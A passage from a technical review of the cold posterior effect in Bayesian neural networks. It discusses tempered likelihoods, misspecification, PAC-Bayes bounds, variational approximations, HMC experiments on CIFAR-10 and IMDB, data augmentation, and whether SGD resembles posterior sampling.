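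The obvious fix is to divide the tempered likelihood by its total over all classes, so that it sums to 1. Kapoor and colleagues tried this with a ResNet-18, and it did not match ordinary tempering or remove the cold posterior effect at any temperature. With two classes, the normalized likelihood approaches a step function as T falls. It is close to 1 whenever the labelled class has the higher probability, so a prediction of 51% counts for about as much as one of 99%, and the likelihood hardly favours confident predictions.

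Another solution is to assign the missing probability to an extra class. Wenzel and colleagues considered this and rejected it as incoherent because the class never occurs in the data, but Kapoor and colleagues see nothing unreasonable in this. In Aitchison's model, the probability of the extra class is the chance that the labellers disagree about an image, which is then left out of the dataset.

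Zhang argues more generally that tempered posteriors are valid Bayesian posteriors for a different likelihood and prior. Write Z(x, θ) for the total of the tempered probabilities over all classes. Then

p(y | x, θ)^(1/T) = [p(y | x, θ)^(1/T) / Z(x, θ)] × Z(x, θ)

The part in brackets sums to one over the classes, so it is a proper likelihood. Z depends on the image but not on its label, so it can be treated as part of the prior. It is near 1 for a network that is confident about some class and near 0 for one that is uncertain. Since the bracketed part failed on its own in Kapoor and colleagues' experiment, the extra weight that Z gives to confident networks probably accounts for much of the cold posterior's benefit.

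In Aitchison's model, Z is the probability that the labellers agree on an image. *Semi-supervised learning objectives as log-likelihoods in a generative model of data curation* (2020) applies this term to images without labels. In benchmarks, these images have usually been filtered for agreement too, so a network should be confident about them. This is a reason, other than better test scores, to let the prior depend on the training images.

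The factorisation makes the posterior legitimate, but the predictions that researchers draw from it may not be. A consistent Bayesian would also use the bracketed likelihood to predict new labels. The usual cold posterior experiment instead predicts with the ordinary softmax, which is correct only if the test images are unfiltered and a single person labels each one.

Kapoor and colleagues also defend tempering on the grounds that a tempered likelihood is equivalent to having 1/T identical labels per image, a model they call uncontroversial. The equivalence is correct, but Wenzel and colleagues objected that those labels do not exist. It is plausible that ten labellers would agree on an image in a carefully labelled benchmark, but the best temperature in Kapoor and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 experiment, 0.001, would require a thousand to agree. Aitchison, whose theory gives the most literal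 defence of tempering, warns that needing very low temperatures may indicate a fault in the prior or the sampler.

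## The view that tempering is a normal correction for a wrong model

Wilson and Izmailov think every model of real data is somewhat wrong, so the cold posterior effect can arise without a particular fault of the kind others have proposed, involving the prior, augmentation or label noise. For almost any realistic model and dataset, they would be very surprised if T = 1 gave the best predictions. They think a modeller who knows the model is wrong should let the posterior reflect this. They recommend tempering the likelihood and choosing T from the data, for example by cross-validation, which tests each candidate value on examples left out of training.

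Supporters of this view expect neural networks to be especially wrong as models of the data. Modellers usually pick a standard architecture without considering how much flexibility the dataset needs, and the prior probably puts too much probability on functions that don't suit any of the datasets people care about.

Defenders of tempering answer the complaint that cold posteriors overcount the data by saying that statisticians have long tolerated something similar. In empirical Bayes, the modeller uses the data to set the width of the prior and then uses it again to compute the posterior. The comparison supports tuning T, but it gives less support to very low values, because empirical Bayes typically reuses the data to set a few numbers, whereas T = 0.01 counts every training example a hundred times.

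This view's main weakness as an explanation is that it fits almost any result. A best temperature of 0.9, 0.001 or 5 would be equally consistent with it. Even the runs without augmentation in which T = 1 was close to optimal do not refute it, because experiments test widely spaced temperatures and performance changes little near the optimum, so the best temperature could still differ slightly from 1. Wilson and Izmailov give a good answer to the claim that a cold optimum discredits Bayesian reasoning, but they do not explain why image classifiers need cooling when statisticians working with misspecified models have mostly recommended warming.

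One of their arguments does give a reason to expect temperatures below 1, rather than above 1, to help. Suppose we estimate the mean of a standard Gaussian in 10 million dimensions, about the number of weights in a modern network, by averaging ten samples. The estimate will be about √(10,000,000/10) = 1,000 away from the true mean. Sampling at T = 0.01 would reduce this distance to 100, so a few cold samples can approximate the T = 1 average better than a few samples drawn at T = 1. This is unlikely to be the main cause of the original effect, though, because Wenzel and colleagues estimated that T = 1 would still perform much worse than colder temperatures even with infinitely many samples.

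### A cold optimum requires underfitting

Zhang proves that misspecification leads to a cold posterior effect only if the standard posterior underfits. The proof concerns tempered likelihoods and starts from the training loss, −log p(D | θ), averaged over the posterior. Write λ for 1/T. As λ rises, this average changes at the rate

d/dλ E[−log p(D | θ)] = −Var[log p(D | θ)]

where both the average and the variance are taken over the tempered posterior. Raising λ shifts probability towards weight settings that fit the training data better, and the shift is faster when the settings differ more in how well they fit. A variance can't be negative, so cooling the likelihood never increases the average training loss.

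Zhang defines the cold posterior effect as a fall in the test loss of the averaged prediction when λ rises slightly above 1. When this happens, the slightly colder posterior has lower training and test losses than the posterior at λ = 1. Zhang says a posterior underfits if another posterior has lower training and test losses, so the effect implies that the posterior at λ = 1 underfits.

This is nearly true by definition. Cooling the likelihood always lowers the training loss, so saying that the posterior underfits adds little to saying that a colder posterior predicts better. In the earlier example with one unknown number, where four observations average 1, tempering the likelihood at T = 0.5 lowers the average training loss from 0.48 to 0.25 (leaving out a constant), whatever the true θ is. The expected test loss falls if θ is 2 but rises if θ is 0, so the standard posterior underfits only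 in the first case. The theorem does rule out explanations in which tempering the likelihood helps by stopping the network from fitting the training data too closely.

A second theorem, proved by Zhang, is more informative. It considers updating the standard posterior on one fresh example from the real world, then averaging the updated posteriors over all the examples that could have come up. A small change in temperature makes no difference to the test loss exactly when this averaged posterior fits the original training data as well as the standard posterior does. Cooling helps if fresh examples would on average improve that fit, and warming helps if they would worsen it.

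When the model is right, new data leave the posterior unchanged on average, because a Bayesian can't expect evidence to move it in a known direction. When labels are cleaner than the model expects, each new label shifts the posterior toward the confident networks that already fit the old labels, so the posterior should be colder. Labels noisier than expected shift it away from those networks, so it should be warmer.

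Zhang confirmed both directions in linear regression with exact posteriors, which agrees with Adlam and colleagues' results for Gaussian processes. In a small convolutional network on MNIST, a very narrow Gaussian prior (width 0.0005) caused severe underfitting and a strong cold posterior effect. The effect was much weaker with the usual width of 1. It was also weaker in larger networks, as expected if they fit the data more easily.

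Wenzel and colleagues had found the opposite for network size. According to Zhang, the results differ because they cooled the whole posterior, which also tightens the prior. Cooling this way must lower U(θ), the training loss plus the weight penalty, but it can raise the training loss alone. The underfitting theorem therefore doesn't cover the original 2020 curves. It probably still applies to them in practice, since Bachmann and colleagues found the same best temperature for an augmented ResNet-20 whether they cooled the whole posterior or only the likelihood.

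Zhang also calls cooling a fully Bayesian remedy, because a tempered posterior is the standard posterior of another model. In regression with Gaussian noise of known variance σ², for example, the other model has the same prior over weights but noise variance Tσ². Zhang concludes that if cooling improves predictions, the other model is less misspecified than the original.

That conclusion doesn't follow. In the example with θ = 2, the noise variance is 1, so the original likelihood is correct. Tempering at T = 0.5 amounts to assuming a variance of 0.5, which is wrong, but it lowers the expected error by reducing the influence of a misleading prior. An equivalent model exists for every T, warm or cold, so its existence can't show that a particular temperature is a good choice.

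### Why statisticians usually recommend warming

The best-known argument for tempering comes from an example in which the standard posterior overfits. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) fitted linear regressions that assumed constant noise to data whose noise varied from point to point. As the dataset grew, the posterior moved towards models with more and more variables instead of settling on a good one. Raising the likelihood to a power below 1, which gives a warm likelihood, produced encouraging results. Their method, SafeBayes, chooses the power by predicting each observation from the earlier ones and comparing the accumulated losses under different powers.

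*Addressing the Inconsistency in Bayesian Deep Learning via Generalized Laplace Approximation* (2024) reviews the theory of why a small enough power works. Let q(y) be the true distribution of an observation and θ* the best setting available in the model. The "strong central condition" requires that, for every θ,

E[(p(y | θ) / p(y | θ*))^λ] ≤ 1

with the average taken over the true distribution. If it holds, the expression q(y) × (p(y | θ)/p(y | θ*))^λ can serve as a new likelihood, since its total over all y is at most one. Used with the original prior, it gives exactly the tempered posterior, because the factors without θ cancel. At θ = θ* it equals q(y), so the new model contains the truth. Zhang's equivalent model, by contrast, exists at every temperature and need not contain the truth.

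For a Gaussian with unknown mean, if the model assumes noise variance σ² and the true variance is s², the condition holds for every T of at least s²/σ². If the assumed variance is 1 and the true variance is 0.5, the posterior can be cooled to T = 0.5, but if the true variance is 2, it must be warmed to at least T = 2. Uneven noise also requires a warmer posterior. If half the observations have no noise and the other half have variance 2, an assumed variance of 1 is right on average, but T must still be at least 2. These thresholds are the lowest temperatures at which the guarantee holds, not necessarily the ones that predict best.

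The strength of the prior also matters, as Zhang's narrow prior on MNIST suggests. In *Spherical Boltzmann machines*, Tulinski, Cocco and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of prior strength in a model simple enough to solve mathematically when the data have very many dimensions. Their energy-based model assigns each possible data point an energy and treats low-energy points as more probable. A "teacher" model generated two training examples, and the researchers calculated how well an average over "student" models reproduced the teacher at each posterior temperature.

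With a weak prior or a weak signal from the teacher, the best posterior was warm, because averaging over many students reduced the noise in their weights. As the prior or the signal became stronger, the best posterior became cold and eventually reached T = 0, which leaves a single best student. Tulinski and colleagues also found that the best posterior could be warm or cold depending on the strength of regularization in Bayesian generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce data that a second network cannot tell from real examples. These are generative models trained on artificial data, so the boundaries between warm and cold won't carry over to image classifiers. But the results show that the best temperature for the same model can be warm or cold depending on one setting of its prior.

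### Temperature in a guarantee on test error

A PAC-Bayes bound is a guarantee on test error that trades fit to the training data against distance from the prior. Pitas and Arbel (2022), in *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes*, point out that such bounds contain a temperature, and that nothing in the mathematics fixes it at 1. Let π be the prior and ρ any distribution over networks. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set,

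test loss ≤ training loss + [KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) + Ψ(λ, n)] / (λn)

where both losses are averages over networks drawn from ρ. KL(ρ‖π) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the prior. Ψ depends on how far the test loss of networks drawn from the prior can exceed their training loss.

For a fixed λ, the distribution that minimises the bound is the posterior with a tempered likelihood at T = 1/λ. Setting λ = 1 gives the standard posterior, or the usual variational objective if ρ must come from a simpler family. Raising λ reduces the penalty for moving away from the prior, but it increases Ψ/(λn), which gives more weight to networks whose training loss is misleadingly low. The best λ balances these two effects, and there is no particular reason for it to equal 1.

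Pitas and Arbel tested this using Gaussian posteriors centred on a trained network, with the same variance for every weight. On three regression datasets and MNIST, the bound closely followed the test loss as the temperature varied, so it captured the cold posterior effect. Computing the bound requires the true data distribution, which they approximated by sampling, so it is not a practical way to choose the temperature.

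Such bounds are also likely to favour cold posteriors even when the model is right, because they limit the average loss of *individual* networks, while a Bayesian predicts with the average of the networks' predictions. Widening the posterior increases the average loss of individual networks but can reduce the loss of the averaged prediction. In the example with one unknown number, where the prior and likelihood are both right, T = 1 gives the best averaged prediction, but T = 0 gives the lowest average loss of individual settings. So although the bound explains why the temperature is free in the theory, a cold optimum of the bound is not evidence of misspecification.

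### When temperature stops mattering

With enough data, many ordinary statistical models don't need a correct temperature at all. The proof of this by McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, rests on two assumptions:

- **Smoothness.** Near the best parameter setting θ*, a small change in the parameters causes only a small change in the predicted distribution.
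- **Concentration.** As the data grow, the posterior puts almost all its probability in a shrinking region around θ*, and the maximum likelihood estimate approaches θ* too.

Under these assumptions, averaging over the posterior gives almost the same prediction as using the single best-fitting setting, which doesn't depend on T. If the model is misspecified, tempering the likelihood can't repair its calibration, because every temperature gives almost the same miscalibrated prediction.

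McLatchie and colleagues state that these assumptions are "never met in Bayesian neural networks", because many weight settings compute the same function and the posterior therefore does not concentrate at a single point. They nevertheless suggest that the cold posterior effect is a case of a more universal phenomenon, and their curves have a similar shape to those for the cold posterior effect. In their simulations, predictions are poor at very warm temperatures and equally good at all temperatures below a threshold that grows roughly as √n. For 50,000 training images, √n is about 220, so T = 1 would be well inside the flat part of the curve, but the augmented ResNet-20 predicted well only at temperatures below 0.1.

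A flat curve also makes it hard to follow Wilson and Izmailov's advice to learn the temperature T from the data. When McLatchie and colleagues chose T by cross-validation on small datasets, they mostly got one of the extremes, which amounts to ignoring either the data or the uncertainty about the parameters.

Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, compared five ways of choosing the power λ in a linear regression that left out a relevant variable, using datasets of 100, 1,000 and 5,000 observations. SafeBayes and cross-validation on squared error gave a roughly constant power as the dataset grew. Cross-validation on the log score of the posterior predictive gave a power that shrank roughly as 1/n, so the total weight on the data stayed about the same.

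The likely reason is that the omitted variable raises the noise variance from the assumed 1 to 2, and only a posterior that stays wide can make the predictions uncertain enough to match. Squared error measures only how close the predicted mean is, so the extra width doesn't improve it. Ray and colleagues also prove that the posterior mean stops behaving like the maximum likelihood estimate once the power falls to around 1/√n. A tuned temperature therefore depends on the tuning method and the score as well as on the fault in the model, so it is a poor measure of how wrong the model is.

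### Cooling can also correct a bad approximation

A cold posterior effect can appear even when the prior and likelihood are right and there is no data augmentation. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) traces one such effect to mean-field variational inference, which approximates the posterior by a distribution in which all the weights are independent. Odgers and colleagues prove that in Bayesian linear regression, this method overstates the average uncertainty of predictions on inputs that resemble the training data, although statisticians usually expect it to understate uncertainty.

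Suppose each weight has a prior variance of 1 and every training input lies along the direction in which all features are equal. The data then constrain the sum of the weights but not the differences between them. As a result, the weights are strongly correlated in the exact posterior, and an approximation that treats them as independent can't represent that correlation. The table shows the variance of the prediction for an input of length 1 in that direction when the data add a precision of 8 along it.

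| Weights | Exact variance | Mean-field variance | Temperature that corrects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 1,024 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

With 1,024 weights, the approximation is almost as uncertain as the prior. Cooling the whole posterior multiplies its variance by T without changing the mean, so the right temperature exactly corrects predictions for inputs in the direction of the training data. For inputs at right angles to the training data, the approximation is too certain. With two weights, the exact variance for these inputs is 1 and the mean-field variance is 0.20, so matching the exact variance would take T = 5.

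Odgers and colleagues found the same pattern in regressions on real datasets. The temperature that best matched the exact posterior was below 1 for test inputs similar to the training data, and higher, often above 1, for unfamiliar ones. They have only preliminary evidence for neural networks, where a wider network trained with a mean-field method was more uncertain than a narrow one about the same data. This mechanism could account for some of the very low temperatures in the variational papers that preceded the 2020 finding, but not for cold optima found with SG-MCMC, which does not force the weights to be independent.

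Tempering only the likelihood, as most variational methods do, is a less complete remedy. *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (Zhang and Randrianarisoa, 2026) analyses linear networks with one hidden layer of M units. As M grows, the mean-field approximation's predictions at T = 1 approach the prior's, regardless of the data. Lowering T as M grows can prevent this, but the mean and variance of the predictions need different rates. The exact posterior's predictive mean can be recovered when T shrinks as 1/√M, but its variance only when T shrinks as 1/M.

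No schedule in which T falls as a fixed power of M recovers both the mean and the variance of the exact posterior. In one simulation, the exact posterior for very wide networks had a mean of 1.03 and a variance of 0.25 at the test input. With T proportional to 1/M, the approximation reached the right variance, but its mean rose to 2.05, the prediction of ordinary least squares, which uses no prior.

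## Whether the effect survives without augmentation and with accurate sampling

Cooling can compensate for a crude approximation, so a cold posterior effect is weak evidence about the posterior unless the sampling is accurate. Izmailov and colleagues therefore ran HMC on the two models from the 2020 experiments. They found that T = 1 predicted well, and concluded that the effect is "largely an artifact of data augmentation". Their conclusion makes one claim about augmentation and another about sampling, and the evidence for each comes from a different experiment.

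### Sixty million passes through the data

Izmailov and colleagues made two small changes to the ResNet-20. They replaced batch normalization with filter response normalization, which normalizes each image separately, and used a smoother activation function so that HMC would accept more proposals. They did not change the text model. They used no data augmentation, partly because random augmentation makes the posterior density vary from one evaluation to the next.

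Successive HMC samples are nearly identical if each simulated path is too short. If the posterior were a round Gaussian with standard deviation α, the simulated particle would oscillate with period 2πα. After a quarter of a period, πα/2, its position would depend only on the random push it was given, so each sample would be independent of the last. Izmailov and colleagues used this path length with the prior's standard deviation as α, since most weights vary about as much under the posterior as under the prior. For CIFAR-10 they set the prior variance to 1/5, which gives a path length of about 0.70, or 70,248 steps per sample at a step size of 0.00001.

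They ran three chains on 512 TPU devices (Google's machine learning chips), discarding the first 50 samples of each and keeping the next 240. Each sample took about an hour. In total, the chains made more than 60 million passes through the data, about 40,000 times as many as the 2020 run. They trained on 40,960 of the 50,000 images so that the data would divide evenly among the chips. On IMDB, with a prior variance of 1/40, each sample took 24,836 steps, and they kept 1,200 samples.

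Izmailov and colleagues checked convergence with R̂, a statistic that compares the variation across all chains with the variation within each one. It is close to 1 if the chains cover the same region and higher if they are stuck in different regions. For the predicted probabilities on test data, R̂ was below 1.1 in 91% of cases on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB. R̂ was very large for some individual weights, so the chains had not mixed fully in weight space. That matters less, because the weights affect predictions only through the function they define. A stronger worry, which they acknowledge, is that all three chains could have missed the same region.

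They also tested how simulation error affects prediction at T = 1 by running 50 iterations on CIFAR-10 at four step sizes without the accept-or-reject rule. The test log-likelihood was −0.331 at the smallest step size, −0.341 at steps five and ten times larger, and −0.895 at steps fifty times larger. Predictions therefore became much worse only when the simulation error was large.

At T = 1, HMC classified 89.6% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. A single SGD network reached 83.4%, and a deep ensemble, which averages 50 separately trained networks, reached 88.5%. HMC also had the best accuracy and log-likelihood on CIFAR-100 and IMDB, though it lost this advantage on corrupted images. These results contradict the 2020 finding that sampling at T = 1 does worse than a single SGD network.

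The comparison is fair, but it makes T = 1 look better than it would against SGD as normally used, because SGD was also run without augmentation. Wenzel and colleagues' SGD network scored 92.2% with augmentation and all 50,000 images, so the HMC result doesn't show that standard Bayes beats ordinary training. The good result on CIFAR-10 didn't depend on HMC, since an SG-MCMC sampler with cyclical step sizes also reached 89.6% at T = 1 without augmentation, using a tiny fraction of the computation.

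### Which temperatures were compared on which data

Izmailov and colleagues varied HMC's temperature only on IMDB. They ran a single chain of 40 samples at each of the temperatures 0.03, 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10, and adjusted the step size so that HMC accepted nearly every move. T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood, while colder posteriors were slightly better calibrated. Wenzel and colleagues had found the best predictions for the same model in a range that includes 0.03 and 0.1.

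On CIFAR-10 the comparison between temperatures used Wenzel and colleagues' published SG-MCMC code, not HMC. It covered two temperatures, with one chain for each setting:

| Normalization | Augmentation | Accuracy, T = 1 | Accuracy, T = 0.1 | Cross-entropy, T = 1 | Cross-entropy, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Filter response | Yes | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
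| Batch | No | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Filter response | No | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Cooling raises accuracy by about four percentage points with augmentation but lowers it by two to three points without augmentation. The type of normalization doesn't change the direction, so whether the effect appears here depends only on augmentation.

In the same figures, augmentation raises accuracy by about one point or less at T = 1, but by six to nine points at T = 0.1. So augmentation does not make the T = 1 predictions worse. Their smaller gain would be expected if the T = 1 posterior gives augmented images too little weight to learn much from them. But cold networks may also overfit without augmentation, which would hide a weakness that T = 1 had all along. Wenzel and colleagues thought that augmentation and batch normalization had limited overfitting at low temperatures. Switching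 augmentation off cannot separate these two explanations.

Wenzel and colleagues had already tried a ResNet-20 with filter response normalization and no augmentation, at more temperatures and with three runs at each. Accuracy was highest at T = 0.019, at 87.8%, compared with 87.1% at T = 1, with standard errors of about 0.15 points. Cross-entropy was almost the same at the two temperatures (0.393 and 0.392). Wenzel and colleagues called the experiment "slightly inconclusive" but thought that cold posteriors remained. Izmailov and colleagues cite the same curves as evidence that T = 1 is near-optimal. The results support that reading better, because the gain was only 0.7 points even at the best of several temperatures, while cooling had gained at least four points on augmented images.

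Strangely, though, the same code and nominally the same network lost more than three points at T = 0.1 in the later experiment. Wenzel and colleagues found that results varied more between runs at low temperatures without augmentation, so a single chain under those conditions is not very reliable.

Noci and colleagues provide the better confirmation. They ran experiments without augmentation on the full CIFAR-10 and SVHN datasets, using six temperatures between 0.001 and 1 and three random seeds, and found that T = 1 was close to optimal. Nabarro and colleagues used a different sampler and found only a minimal effect on CIFAR-10.

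Noci and colleagues warn against reading the HMC study as proof that poor sampling caused the original effect. A sampler that uses less compute also shows no effect on these images without augmentation, so HMC's accuracy can't be what removed it. But Izmailov and colleagues left HMC with augmentation to future work, so their results don't show directly that an accurately sampled posterior on augmented photographs would predict badly at T = 1. Kapoor and colleagues' small HMC experiment with mirrored spiral points suggests that it could.

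### Augmentation, curation and dataset size compared

Curation discards images, so a cold posterior effect in a curated dataset might be due only to the dataset's smaller size. To check this, Noci and colleagues compared random subsets of SVHN, random subsets with augmentation, and subsets of a curated pool, each at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 training images. They chose the number of simulated labellers so that curation left about 17,000 to 18,000 images in the pool, then sampled from those at random. The images kept their original labels, so the curated and random subsets differed only in which images they contained.

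Random subsets of SVHN already show a cold posterior effect without augmentation, so the comparison measures how much augmentation or curation adds. The augmented subsets show a strong effect. Noci and colleagues conclude that small datasets, augmentation and synthetic curation can each produce the effect on its own, and that effects seen in practice probably have more than one cause.

The design controls for size, which the earlier curation experiments did not. But because it keeps the original labels, it tests only the removal of ambiguous images. Curation is also supposed to replace unreliable labels with agreed ones, so a weak result for curation here would not refute the idea that clean labels matter.

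### The dispute over film reviews

The IMDB experiment matters because it is the only original experiment in which augmentation can't explain the effect. Unlike Wenzel and colleagues, Izmailov and colleagues found that cooling didn't help on IMDB, but they changed both the sampler, from SG-MCMC to HMC, and the prior variance, from 1 to 1/40 or 1/50 (the paper gives both figures for the temperature experiment).

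Duffield, Donatella and colleagues (2024) come closest to separating these changes in *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors*. They used the same text model and a prior variance of 1/40, but sampled with small batches of 32 reviews. One version took 27 samples from a single chain, and another averaged the end points of 15 separate chains. Both showed only a very mild cold posterior effect.

| Sampler | Prior variance 1 | Prior variance about 1/40 |
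|---|---|---|
| SG-MCMC | Best T between 0.01 and 0.2 | Very mild effect |
| HMC | Not covered by these three temperature sweeps | T = 1 best |

The top row suggests that a narrower prior is enough to remove most of the effect, even with an imperfect sampler. One possible reason is that cooling also narrows the prior. At the temperatures Wenzel and colleagues found best, the prior's effective variance was between 0.01 and 0.2, a range that includes 1/40. Cooling may have helped partly by supplying the prior that the later studies started with. The prior's width should matter on this task, since the model has 2.7 million weights and Izmailov and colleagues found that the prior dominated the posterior's log-density.

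Inaccurate sampling may still contribute to the effect, however. With HMC at T = 1, widening the prior did little harm on IMDB. Izmailov and colleagues also ran the 2020 code on IMDB with its default settings. At T = 1 it reached an accuracy of 85.5% and a cross-entropy of 0.35, compared with about 81% and 0.45 in the original paper. They don't identify which setting made the difference, but they suspect small batches and large steps, and note that the original text model did well at T = 1 with large batches.

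The two explanations may also combine, because a wider prior gives the sampler more space to cover. By the quarter-period rule, an HMC path at variance 1 would be about six times as long as one at 1/40, and Izmailov and colleagues chose 1/50 for their temperature sweep to save steps. The original sampler's accuracy at T = 1 also depended heavily on its settings. An HMC temperature sweep at variance 1 would mostly settle the question. Until someone runs one, the 2020 result on IMDB is weak evidence that an accurately sampled posterior needs cooling.

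Duffield and colleagues conclude more broadly that the effect comes mostly from crude approximations. They also tried variational inference and the Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around a trained network using the curvature of the loss. They treated the weights as independent in both methods, and both showed a strong cold posterior effect with the same prior. The variational inference result fits the theory of Odgers and colleagues, but that theory doesn't apply to the samplers used on augmented images.

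### "Sufficient but not necessary"

Noci and colleagues describe data augmentation as sufficient but not necessary for the cold posterior effect. Turning it on can produce the effect in a model that otherwise lacks it, but the effect also occurs without it.

Data augmentation is not always enough to produce a cold posterior effect. Kapoor and colleagues found that T = 1 was still the best temperature they tested when the only augmentation was a left-right flip. It is safer to say that the usual combination of flips and crops is enough to produce the effect.

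For the second half, Noci and colleagues cite the 2020 result on IMDB, the least secure example available. Their own results are better evidence, particularly those on the two Gaussian clusters, where they used all the data at every step. Adlam and colleagues' regression example needs no sampler. The reinforcement learning agents of van der Vaart and colleagues also did better at low temperatures without augmentation, though that evidence is less direct.

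Izmailov and colleagues report no evidence for a general cold posterior effect. This conflicts with Noci and colleagues' findings less than it seems to. The effect can clearly occur without augmentation, but standard image classifiers trained on full benchmarks mostly don't need cooling when augmentation is turned off.

Sommer and Rügamer attribute much of the effect to augmentation and the choice of likelihood, and they contrast these causes with "a flawed target distribution". The contrast is odd because the likelihood helps define the posterior that the sampler targets. If the likelihood is wrong, the target is flawed, even if the prior and the sampler are fine.

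### Newer samplers and larger models

Sampling methods have improved since these experiments, and one comparison with the stored HMC samples shows how an ordinary sampler can fall short. *Parameter Expanded Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2025) replaces each weight matrix with a product of several matrices, which lets the sampler move further. The experiment started this method and a standard SG-MCMC sampler from one of Izmailov and colleagues' HMC checkpoints on CIFAR-10, and drew ten networks from each:

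| Sampler | Cross-entropy of individual networks | Cross-entropy of their average |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.800 | 0.381 |
| Standard SG-MCMC | 0.690 | 0.464 |
| Parameter-expanded SG-MCMC | 0.739 | 0.353 |

HMC's networks are individually the worst, but their predictions differ so much that their average is far better than any one of them. The standard sampler stays closer to its starting point, so averaging helps it less. A sampler like this could make T = 1 look worse than it is, because cooling improves the individual networks and the sampler has already lost much of the variation in predictions that would have made averaging worthwhile at T = 1.

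Without augmentation, the new method also beat the standard one at every temperature tested. For augmented images, the researchers set T to 0.01 to account for the augmentation. That choice is good evidence of how practitioners now treat the problem, but it isn't evidence of which temperature is best, because the researchers set the value by hand.

There is much less evidence for language models. Duffield and colleagues retrained the last attention layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on science textbooks, then had it complete 100 factual statements. An average of ten sampled networks had a loss of 4.40, compared with 4.20 for SGD. SGD corresponds to a temperature of zero, so its lower loss is consistent with a cold posterior effect. But the gap is only about 1.4 times the standard deviation between SGD runs, and the comparison covers only two temperatures. *Bridging Singular Learning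 Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) samples across a wide range of temperatures, for seven components of a network at six points in training. However, it measures learning coefficients rather than predictions on held-out data, and its chains failed the convergence checks at the lowest temperatures.

### What each explanation predicts

The table below compares the simplest version of each explanation against five tests. It leaves out the view that all models are somewhat misspecified, because that view is compatible with every result. Adding random labels is a poor test, since several explanations predict the same outcome. Switching augmentation off is more informative. It provides evidence against a bad prior or a bad sampler as the main cause of the large effect on CIFAR-10, although overfitting at low temperatures may hide a fault at T = 1. The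 results on small datasets show that augmentation can't fully explain the effect.

| Test | Bad prior | Augmentation miscounts the evidence | Model expects too much label noise | Inaccurate sampling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation off | Effect stays | Effect goes | Effect stays, perhaps weaker | Effect stays | Little or none on full CIFAR-10 and SVHN; disputed on IMDB |
| Small dataset, no augmentation | Stronger effect | No effect | Larger gain from cooling | No clear prediction | Stronger on SVHN, MNIST and IMDB; almost none on CIFAR-10 |
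| Exact or near-exact inference | Effect stays | Effect stays if the data are augmented | Effect stays | Effect goes | Present in Gaussian processes that overstate the noise; absent with HMC on IMDB |
| Random labels added | Effect shrinks and can reverse | Effect shrinks | Effect shrinks, then reverses | No clear prediction | Shrank, then reversed |
| Valid likelihood for augmented images | Effect stays | Effect goes, if the invalid likelihood is the fault | Effect stays | Effect stays | Stayed in three of four cases |

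## Whether ordinary training behaves like sampling from a Bayesian posterior

The cold posterior experiments tested networks sampled from a posterior, but most networks come from a single run of SGD or a variant of it. The best-known Bayesian explanation of why these networks generalize claims that the architecture gives simple functions a large share of the prior over functions, and that SGD finds each function with a probability close to its posterior probability.

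### Why random weights favour simple functions

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) studies a problem small enough to count the possible functions. The network receives seven binary digits and outputs 0 or 1. There are 128 possible inputs, so there are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, possible functions. When the network trains on 64 of the inputs, about 2 × 10^19 functions fit every training label. A learner that picked one of these at random would do no better than chance on the other 64 inputs.

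The team gave a ten-layer network random weights 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They measured a function's complexity, K, by how far a compression method could shorten its list of 128 outputs. The prior over functions fell roughly as 2^(−K), so simple functions were far more probable than complex ones. But the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K. The two trends cancel, so the prior gives every level of complexity about the same total probability.

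A slightly weaker preference for simplicity would not be enough. If the prior fell as 2^(−0.8K), the total probability at complexity K would grow as 2^(0.2K). Functions of complexity 120 would then have about a million times the total probability of functions of complexity 20.

Training data rule out functions that don't fit them, and a function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random training examples with probability about (1 − ε)^m. With 64 examples, this probability is about 4% for a function that is wrong on 5% of inputs, but only 5 × 10^−20 for one that is wrong on 50%. Mingard and colleagues multiplied this probability by the prior at each level of complexity, which closely predicted how complex SGD's solutions were.

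They also weakened the preference for simplicity by using larger random weights in networks whose units apply tanh, an S-shaped function. With weights eight times larger, the simplest functions still had about 10^25 times the average probability, but the prior as a whole favoured complex functions. The trained networks then did much worse on simple targets. Larger weights also hurt the performance of fully connected tanh networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

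Changing the prior and seeing the trained networks change is better evidence than a correlation. But the random weights that set the prior are also SGD's starting point, which can affect how well SGD does even when the prior over functions stays the same. The prior is the more likely cause here because the predictions of complexity were accurate. The team does not rule out useful biases in SGD itself and suspects that these account for much of the recent progress in large models such as GPT-4.

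### How often SGD finds each function

Earlier comparisons between SGD and posterior sampling looked at how SGD moves through the space of weights. With a constant learning rate, SGD keeps moving around an optimum. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, show that with the right settings, the distribution of its positions approximates the posterior. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, show that SGD would sample at a temperature proportional to its noise level if the noise were equally strong in every direction and at every point, but real gradient noise is uneven. The analogy also doesn't require a temperature of 1. SGD might resemble sampling at a low temperature, so the cold posterior effect doesn't count against the analogy.

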